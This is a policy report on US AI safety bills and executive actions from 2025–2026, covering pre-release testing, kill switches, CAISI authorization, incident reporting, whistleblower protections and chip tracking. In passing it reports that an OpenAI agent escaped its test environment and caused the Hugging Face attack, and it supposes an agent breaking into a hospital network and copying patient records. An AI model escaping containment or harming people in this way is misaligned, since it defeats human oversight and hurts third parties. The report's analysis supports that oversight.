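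In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a more detailed assessment, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, on its governance team's website as the author's personal view. It praised the bill's provision for disclosure before release, its attention to loss of control and superintelligence, and its deadline for a permanent plan. The author was pleased that even nationalization was under consideration, and also valued the bill as a precedent for imposing costs on AI development when necessary, much the same prospect that worries Coyle.

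The author thought the bill looked great overall and its problems were small, but pointed out two omissions. The plan for Congress would not have to cover superintelligence built abroad, which would threaten Americans just as much. Developers also would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally, so a dangerous system could exist for months before the government learned of it.

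The second criticism is a little too strong. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone taking steps to start a large training run, and the duty to answer the department's requests is separate from the ban on release. So the department could try to ask about an unreleased model, though it would have to know the model existed. A company might also argue that a partly trained model had not yet crossed the threshold.

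The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 made this gap look more serious. It began when an OpenAI agent using an unreleased prototype escaped its test environment during an internal evaluation. The ban on deployment in S. 2938 would not have applied, because OpenAI had not offered the prototype to anyone.

### The bill in committee

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, even though the Energy Department would run the program. A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Besides Blumenthal, the cosponsors included Blackburn, who chaired a subcommittee, according to Chemical Facility Security News.

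The bill had received no hearing or markup by June, and probably hasn't had one since. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, was more interested in federal rules that would prevent what he called a chaotic patchwork of state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In the autumn he was occupied with the talks on Thune and Klobuchar's bill, which stalled. S. 2938 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts on it in the lame-duck session.

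Industry opposition was one obstacle, but developers differed on regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already urging Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods before release, though he did not endorse this bill. In June 2026 he went further than S. 2938, proposing mandatory testing by outside organizations and saying governments should be able to block high-risk releases.

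### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump adopted a voluntary form of early government access to AI models on 2 June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework with developers. A company could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before the company shared it with other trusted partners. The order called for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property safeguards, which S. 2938 did not include.

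The government would test models' hacking abilities against a classified standard to decide which ones the framework covered. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects classified networks, would set the threshold. The test did not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The order stated that its framework did not authorize mandatory licensing or any requirement for clearance before release. By late July the White House had shown draft standards to the developers but not to the public.

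The administration showed that it could block a model without a licensing law. About two weeks after the order, it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both models from public use worldwide because it could not screen out foreign users in real time. The Commerce Department lifted the last controls on 30 June. Also in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organizations at the White House's request.

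These events weaken the argument that a testing law would introduce government control where none existed. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the approval requirements were secret and kept changing. A statute could at least set out in advance what a company had to do and how it could appeal, though S. 2938 would need amending to do either well.

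### The bills that followed

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, S. 5061, on 21 July. It would require companies to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Companies would not need approval to release the model, and they would not have to fix anything the NSA found, as the law firm King & Spalding noted in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill is milder than the mandatory government testing described in Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

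Warner's bill determines which models it covers by their capabilities instead of compute. It covers models that perform very well, or could be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work out how to measure this. A capability test can cover a dangerous model even if it is small, but the developer would have to know that its model was dangerous before the NSA had seen it.

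The fine would start at $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938, and the company would first get seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company could therefore release a model without notice, sell it until the Attorney General complained, and still avoid the fine by meeting that deadline.

Two days after Warner, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which deals with AI systems after release. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours,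 but would have to obey in the meantime.

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the operator earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means one particular model, every new model would be exempt at first, because it would have earned nothing the year before. Homeland Security could correct this by rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) indicates that the bill also might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that outsiders can use.

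Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would permanently ban systems that surpass human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold that included systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

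The bill would also bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning models at or above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. After that, a developer would need approval to release such a model, and the department could order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke the law could face 20 years in prison.

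These powers would close both gaps identified in the MIRI post, since the bill covers training and commits the United States to seeking international agreements. However, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Several employees of AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

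Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model before its release, and could take another 30. It would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reported that the company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill comes much closer than S. 2938 to requiring government approval, though it limits how long the review can take, which S. 2938 does not.

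The FRONTIER Act relies more heavily on private testers. Gottheimer argues that they can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

| Measure | Trigger | Agency | Main power | Latest stage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | More than 10^26 training operations | Energy Department | Demand materials, run tests, and bar release by developers that don't take part | Referred to Senate Commerce, September 2025 |
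| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | NSA sets the threshold; several agencies run the framework | Examine a model for up to 30 days if the developer agrees | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061 | High performance at tasks that pose serious risks | NIST board and NSA | Demand access 21 days before release | Introduced 21 July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Over $100 million in computing and at least $500 million in revenue | Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | In House Homeland Security, November 2026 |
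| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 / H.R. 10538 | 10^25 operations for the pause; capabilities for the permanent ban | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Stop development, refuse release and disable systems | Referred to Senate Commerce and House Oversight |
| American AI Security Act | Foundation models covered by Commerce Department rules | Commerce Department and NSA | Delay release for up to 60 days and require changes | Referred to House Energy and Commerce and House Intelligence |

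Which models a measure covers matters as much as the powers it grants. Suppose the company with the virus problem found better methods and trained an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations. S. 2938 would no longer cover the model, and the executive order would cover it only if it was also good at hacking. Warner's bill would still give the NSA access if the model's biological abilities met the board's standard, but could not stop the release. Sanders and Casar's bill would stop the company from training the model during the pause.

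Lieu may be in the best position to move his bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November, which will make him their fourth-ranking leader when they take control in January. He wants the House to pass the bill before then, but it was still in committee on 26 November. Gottheimer hopes to start with national security and critical infrastructure in the next Congress.

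## Bills to give the federal AI testing institute a legal basis, and to require incident reports

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that S. 2938 would bypass, already tests frontier models when developers agree. It is part of NIST, and no law sets out what it must do. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute under the 2023 executive order on AI. Since 2024, members of both parties have tried to write it into law, with support from safety groups and the largest AI companies. Other bills would require developers to disclose more about their models or report incidents.

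### What a law would change

A cabinet secretary can rename, redirect or close an office that exists only by executive action. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, which left the institute's future in some doubt, as MeriTalk reported. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told TechCrunch that a president who repealed the order "would dismantle the AISI" (article reposted by the blog mesazona, 2024).

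He was only partly right. In February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, NIST employees were bracing for firings, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). But the institute survived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present name later that year, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), removing the word "safety" from the title.

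A law could define the office's mission, so that a new secretary could not quietly drop, for example, its work on biological weapons. It could also authorize a budget, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Special hiring rules would help the office compete with AI companies for staff.

The office depends on AI companies for access to their unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in 2024, but developers don't have to sign them. A law could require the office to offer such agreements and protect the companies' confidential information, while leaving the companies free to refuse. Even with such a law, a president could appoint a director with no interest in the job.

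### The two institute bills of 2024

The Future of AI Innovation Act, by Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, covered the institute, shared test facilities, prize competitions and cooperation with allied governments. The AI Advancement and Reliability Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, covered only the institute and a group of outside advisers. A spokesperson for the House committee's Republicans called the House bill "stripped down" in FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills*, and said the items it left out were already part of NIST's core work.

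| | Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178 | AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Office | AI Safety Institute, within 90 days | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, no deadline |
| Main duties | Develop voluntary practices, assess AI systems, support red-teaming, publish security tools | Evaluate AI systems, research ways to measure them, help agencies reduce AI risks |
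| Test facilities | Joint program of NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | None |
| Special hiring authority | 30 experts, until 2035 | 15 experts, until 2029 |
| Funding | No figure | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Company information | Confidential | No government may use it to regulate the company |
| Expiry | Test program ends after seven years | Whole section ends after six years |
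| Committee vote | Voice vote, 31 July 2024 | Voice vote, 11 September 2024 |

Tsalidis and Klein (2024) compared the two bills for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?* They liked the Senate bill's test facilities, which would check models for hacking skills and the ability to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They preferred the House bill's mission because it put more emphasis on safety. Both bills relied on companies to volunteer and gave the office no power to enforce rules.

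Their main complaint was that the House bill banned federal and state governments from using a company's information to regulate it. If a developer's own files showed that its model could help someone make a virus, officials could not have used those files to restrict the model. The best argument for the ban is that companies share information voluntarily and would share less if it might lead to new rules. That argument is reasonable for routine testing but weak for urgent dangers, for which the bill made no exception.

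Tsalidis and Klein also thought the staff limits were far too low, but they seem to have read the 15 and 30 positions as the whole staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) describes the House provision as authority to hire experts outside the normal process. The Senate bill, as introduced in April, let the director hire other employees as needed.

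Funding was a more serious problem. The House bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), required the center to be created only if Congress provided the money. Zoe Lofgren, the House committee's senior Democrat, cosponsored the bill but said that it "significantly underfunds" the work and that a new name would cause confusion abroad. Her colleague Haley Stevens proposed removing the bill's $10 million figure so that Congress could give more, then withdrew the amendment. The Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, called $10 million "more than enough" and said that omitting a figure would amount to a blank check.

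### The push in the 2024 lame-duck session

On 21 October 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the trade association Information Technology Industry Council (2024) sent congressional leaders a letter asking Congress to authorize and fund the institute by the end of the year. They were among its 66 signers, as were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Center for AI Policy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. The signers cited both bills without choosing between them.

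A similar letter in July had 49 signers. FLI signed that one but not the October letter, and published its criticisms of both bills three weeks later. An April letter on appropriations for NIST's AI work had more than 80 signers, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024).

NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that after the election Obernolte was "very optimistic" that at least part of his bill would pass, perhaps inside the defense bill. Lieu saw "a reasonable shot". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, doubted that Republicans would agree to anything that cost money or resembled regulation, and said that legislation without more money was "just noise".

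Senator Ted Cruz, then the Commerce Committee's senior Republican and soon to be its chairman, objected most openly. At the July markup he said the bill would write into law an institute "run by White House political officials and members of big tech". He also complained that Biden had put NIST in charge of guiding the standards agencies would use to regulate AI. He proposed replacing the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order and anything like it, but no other senator supported him, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024).

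The bill gave the institute no regulatory power, so Cruz's objection applies more to Biden's order than to the bill. But voluntary standards can become compulsory if another law refers to them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) lists Thune and Klobuchar's bill, which included a certification duty, among those approved that day.

The committee adopted a Cruz amendment that restricted what federal AI policies could include about race and sex. Tsalidis and Klein feared that it would hamper research on bias, and Cruz still did not support the bill. That winter, he and a few other Republican holdouts kept several AI measures, including this one, out of must-pass bills. Young offered to rename the institute and edit the bill's text, and said nobody had ever raised "a substantive objection".

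The final defense bill, published on 7 December, left out many AI proposals, as National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) noted. Ten days later, congressional leaders unveiled a year-end spending package, the last opportunity to pass such proposals in that Congress. Axios' *Congress slips AI, China competition bills into CR* (2024) reported that the package included a measure on deepfake pornography and limits on investment in Chinese technology. Both institute bills died when that Congress ended on 3 January.

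### CAISI's money and the bill of 2026

Congress funded CAISI before giving it a legal basis. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the fiscal 2026 package allowed up to $10 million for the center's work on AI testing and standards. It also required NIST to spend at least $55 million on its existing research into measuring AI. Because only the $55 million is a minimum, NIST has much more freedom to reduce spending on CAISI than on its older programs.

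Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on 26 February 2026, with CAISI in place of the Safety Institute. In the House, Obernolte and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on 18 June. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, according to its *Full Committee Markup*.

The bill was part of a package that grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the committee approved eleven bills in July. The committee's announcement lists ten, all from the June markup. The figure of eleven may count all the bills the sponsors split their draft into, some of which went to other committees.

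H.R. 9363 would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version from just before the markup, would have the director set up voluntary testing agreements with developers. Tests could be classified and would cover risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Loss of control is not on the list, though the director could treat it as a national security risk.

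The director could choose whether to publish the results. The bill also kept the clause FLI had criticized in 2024, which banned using a company's information to regulate that company.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 through 2032, double the center's 2026 ceiling. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill's progress. The section would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the center would lose its legal basis about three months into fiscal 2032, the last year of authorized funding.

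### Disclosure and incident reports

Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what companies disclose about their models' training data and limitations. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended. In September 2024, the House Science Committee approved a voluntary alternative, the AI Development Practices Act, under which NIST would catalog good ways of describing AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024).

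Two weeks later the committee approved the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, by Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, with Obernolte and Beyer. The bill would have had NIST update the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws, to take account of AI. NIST would also have worked with the Department of Homeland Security on voluntary reporting of AI incidents, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). Voluntary reporting can bring in near misses that people would hide if they feared a penalty, but a company with a serious incident has the most reason not to report it.

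The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists ten bills, including the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which appears from its title to be a successor to the 2024 bill.

The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, which safety groups endorsed, would require developers to report incidents within seven days. Congress would receive notice within 48 hours.

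Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its agents has broken into a hospital's network and copied patient records. Counted from discovery, the deadline for reporting is 8 March. If the developer waits until then and the 48 hours start when the government receives the report, Congress hears by 10 March. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day limit, the developer could wait until 16 March to tell the government.

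When the reporting period starts matters as much as how many days it lasts. Counting from discovery gives more time to a company that monitors its agents badly, but if the count starts at the break-in, the deadline could pass before the company knows anything has happened. Seven days is also long for an attack that is still going on. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure calls for companies to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. A longer limit gives engineers time to work out what the agent did, but a short first notice followed by a fuller report would provide both early warning and time to investigate.

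### Why industry support was not enough

The companies' support removed one common obstacle, but it could not secure floor time or overcome a senator's objection. The companies also had little reason to fight hard for the institute bills, because they were already working with the institute and could continue to do so if the bills failed.

Cruz's opposition and the institute's association with Biden explain much of the failure in 2024. They explain less of the delay in 2026, when Trump's administration had already renamed the institute and every committee member who voted supported the House bill. Still, none of the Science Committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Obernolte told Saxena that the process was "frustratingly slow."

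Obernolte suggested combining the package into one bill for a vote in December. That would save floor time, but it could tie the CAISI bill to the draft's limits on state AI laws, the part that had drawn the most opposition.

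## Protection for AI company employees who report dangers

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers that their company ignores or hides, so the government would not have to rely only on companies to report their own failures. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R. 3460.

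### The gap in existing law

The United States has no general whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lets most federal civil servants report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. Employees of private companies rely on narrower laws, most of which deal with one kind of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies.

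An AI developer can put the public in danger without doing anything these laws cover. If a company releases a model that gives expert help with making a virus, an employee who warns an agency may have no illegal act to report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says most state laws have the same gap and names New York as the exception. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects safety warnings, but only about dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

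Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had warned a federal agency before the Hugging Face attack that the company's agents could escape from their test environment.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 with nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company he had already earned. To be sure of keeping it, he had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. He refused and expected to lose the money, but OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute.

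In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking up, and that whistleblower laws didn't protect them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to punish employees who went public after every other way of raising concerns had failed.

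Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that year about the company's nondisclosure agreements, some of which were allegedly so restrictive that they broke the law. He has since said that AI insiders also came to him. The Whistleblowers Blog quoted him as saying in June 2025, "They want to expose it," but he gave no details.

This evidence comes from a few people, most of whom were already worried about AI. It can't show how many others wanted to report something but kept quiet. But a confidentiality agreement that works prevents complaints, so having few complaints doesn't mean the problem is small.

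### What the bill would protect

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, not only AI companies. It sets no threshold for model size.

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an AI system about as capable as the best of its time. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger standard already protects civil servants, and the bill extends it to private companies, so employees could report a danger even if no law had been broken. A mistaken report would still be protected if the employee's belief was reasonable.

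Employees could report to a manager or anyone else at the company with authority to investigate or fix the problem. They could also go straight to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation. It does not mention journalists, outside safety researchers, or coworkers with no power to act.

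An employer could not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for making a protected report. An employee who faced such retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under a procedure that Congress created for airline workers who report safety problems. Under that procedure, employees have 90 days to file and must show that their report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report.

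This burden of proof matters because an employer's motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. If her concerns had met the bill's definitions, the timing alone might have been enough to make OpenAI prove its case.

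If the Labor Department has not made a final decision after 180 days, and the employee has not delayed it in bad faith, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the time limit for a claim as six years, which makes the bill sound more generous than it is. The six years apply to the lawsuit, which has to follow a complaint to the department, and an employee who waited a year to complain would probably be too late. The employee must also sue within three years of learning the relevant facts, and people who lose their job usually know right away.

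An employee who won their case would get the job back with the same seniority and receive twice their back pay, plus interest. The employer would also pay damages, including the employee's legal costs. AI companies often pay their staff partly in stock, and the bill doesn't specify whether lost stock counts as back pay. If it does, the employer would owe twice the stock's value. The bill imposes no fine. Unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's program for reports of securities fraud and a separate bill on chip smuggling, it offers whistleblowers no reward.

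No contract could take these rights away, and an employer could not force a worker into private arbitration first. So a clause in an exit agreement that barred a former employee from telling Congress about a dangerous model would be unenforceable.

Under the bill, OpenAI could not have used the agreement Kokotajlo refused to sign to keep him from warning a regulator or a senator. But the agreement also barred public criticism, which the bill doesn't protect. A company could still offer departing employees money to stay silent in public, as long as the agreement left them free to go to the government.

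### Two employees, two outcomes

Suppose an engineer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of her company's newest model from a badly secured server. Her managers decide to tell no one. She tells a member of the House, and the company fires her on 1 March 2027.

The security lapse she reported led to the theft of one of the best models available, so it meets the definition of a vulnerability. She could report it to any member of Congress without going to her managers first. She has until 30 May to complain to the Labor Department. If she files on 1 April and the department has not decided by 28 September, she can go to court. If she earns $300,000 a year and loses two years' pay, or $600,000, the company owes her $1.2 million plus interest and her legal costs.

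An employee who reported that an intruder had stolen a three-year-old model would have a harder case for protection, because the bill's definition of a vulnerability covers only systems comparable to the state of the art. She would have to argue instead that the company had broken a federal law or failed to deal with a danger to national security.

Her colleague gives a newspaper test results suggesting that another of the company's models could help someone make a dangerous virus. The bill does not protect him, even if the results are correct and the company has ignored them for months. If he had also warned his manager, he could argue that the company fired him for the warning. The company would answer that it fired him for the leak, and could probably prove that easily.

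Treating the two employees differently makes sense because a newspaper might publish details that help an attacker, while an agency can check a claim in private. Other laws on corporate whistleblowers have similar limits. In 2011, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the press. The 1989 law does protect civil servants who go to the press, unless the information is classified or another law forbids its release.

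But the officials who receive a report may be too busy to act on it, or too close to the company. In the OpenAI dispute, press coverage made the company back down, not a regulator. The bill has no provision protecting employees who go public after an agency has had time to respond, for example 90 days. Congress could add one, which would be close to what the letter's signers wanted.

### Who supported it

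Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, joined Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, in introducing the bill. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, signed on later, according to BillTrack50, bringing the total to three Republicans and four Democrats. Ted Lieu cosponsored Obernolte's version in the House.

The sponsors made somewhat different arguments for the bill. Coons said he had long worried that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators or the public do (Senator Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Obernolte called the protection of people who report security vulnerabilities "a matter of national security", an argument more likely to win over Republicans who dislike regulation.

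Six groups endorsed the bill when the senators announced it. Three are safety groups: the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The other three, the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Anti-Fraud Coalition, work on whistleblowing and fraud in general. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the announcement from Senator Grassley's office, quotes CAIP's director calling the bill "important and well-drafted". CAIP had written a model bill on the same subject, but the announcement does not indicate whether Grassley's staff used it. Neither senator's announcement listed an AI company as a supporter, whereas several AI companies had endorsed the 2024 bill on the federal testing institute.

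Twenty-two groups wrote later in 2025 to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). They argued that insiders had often warned the public about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". According to Senator Grassley's office, the signers included the National Whistleblower Center, ARI, Encode, the Secure AI Project, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the National Consumers League and the National Employment Law Project. CAIP, which closed that year, was not among them. The range of signers suggests that the bill appealed to groups well beyond those that worry about AI catastrophes.

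### Trade secrets, vague terms and overlapping laws

Employees may have to explain how a model works to show that it is dangerous, and developers treat much of that information as a trade secret. The bill reduces the risk of leaks by not protecting disclosures to the press or the public. A member of Congress could still reveal a secret in a speech, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate.

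The bill protects only a "lawful act" and doesn't specify whether employees may copy company documents to support a report. A 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If an employee handed over files about a danger that broke no law, the company could not fire her for the report but might still sue her over the files. Congress could fix this by extending the 2016 protection to reports of serious danger.

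The bill's key phrase also looks vague, since people disagree about which AI dangers are "substantial and specific". Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal whistleblower law has used these words for decades and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe. That is a good answer to employers who fear that the phrase could mean anything, but it is less reassuring for employees, because courts consider how likely the harm is and how soon it might happen. A report that a model can already help make a virus might well qualify, but a warning that the company's next few models could escape human control might be too speculative.

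An employee has to believe that the company failed to respond "appropriately" to the danger, but the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. If the company has started an investigation that the employee considers a sham, a jury might have to decide whether her view was reasonable. Employees who go to Congress on the day they discover a problem take a greater risk, because the company has hardly had time to respond.

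The main reason for the bill is that existing law gives little protection to employees who report dangers that are legal. But the bill also covers any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the use of AI, so it overlaps much more with existing law when someone reports a crime or a breach of regulations. Suppose a warehouse worker is fired for reporting that an AI-guided robot has been running without a guard that federal safety rules require. He could sue for double back pay. A coworker fired for reporting a missing guard on an ordinary conveyor belt would have 30 days to complain under the main workplace safety law and could not sue under it. The robot does not seem to justify so large a difference. A committee could fix this by limiting the bill to companies that develop AI or to violations that create a serious danger.

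Even where laws overlap, a statute can protect employees from changes in an agency's policy. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned financial companies in a circular that broad confidentiality agreements could violate whistleblower law, but it later withdrew the circular. In May 2026 Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked the Senate to take up a resolution against the withdrawal, according to the floor record on congress.wiki (2026). If Grassley's bill became law, an agency could not withdraw its ban on waivers, because only Congress could repeal the ban.

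### No vote in committee

In May 2026, BillTrack50 listed no action on S. 1792 after its referral to the HELP Committee. Grassley's chairmanship of another committee helped little, because he could not schedule a markup in HELP, which Cassidy chaired. The House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025.

Supporters then tried to get the protections into larger bills. Obernolte and Lieu included support for AI whistleblowers in the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, which they introduced on 27 April 2026 and which combined more than 20 earlier proposals. Broadband Breakfast reported that neither that bill nor H.R. 3460 had received a markup as of 26 November. The draft of the Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower protections.

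In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues praised the amendment for covering contractors, although the 2025 bill already covers independent contractors. They also considered it the proposal's best chance of a vote. But the July vote to open debate on the defense bill failed, so senators could not yet vote on amendments.

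In late September, Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent before senators left to campaign. Legal 500 reports the attempt but not who stopped it or why, and senators can object privately. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

Senators had blocked other requests for unanimous consent that month. On 16 September Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring an emergency shutdown switch in advanced AI systems. Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would need a switch in software that analyzes prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy rejected Paul's proposal for a committee to study superintelligence. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked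 a request to pass a bill on data centers and electricity costs by offering his own bill instead, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

Nothing on record links either senator to the failure of Grassley's request. Paul's complaint about broad coverage would also apply to S. 1792, which covers nearly every employer that uses AI, but his complaint about new technical requirements would not, because the bill doesn't require anyone to build or change a product.

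If the bill dies with this Congress, Schatz and Slotkin could reintroduce it in the next one, when they will be in the majority and Grassley will be in the minority.

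## Location verification for exported AI chips

The Chip Security Act has progressed further in Congress than the whistleblower bill. It would require companies that sell AI chips, rather than those that build models, to check that the advanced chips they export have not ended up in China or another restricted country.

Safety groups care about chips because chips are the easiest part of AI development for a government to track. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them quickly, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies design and which run in large buildings that use a lot of power. A government that knows where the chips are can enforce its export limits, and could more easily check whether other countries were keeping any agreement to stop AI development, such as the halt MIRI wants.

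### How chips reach China

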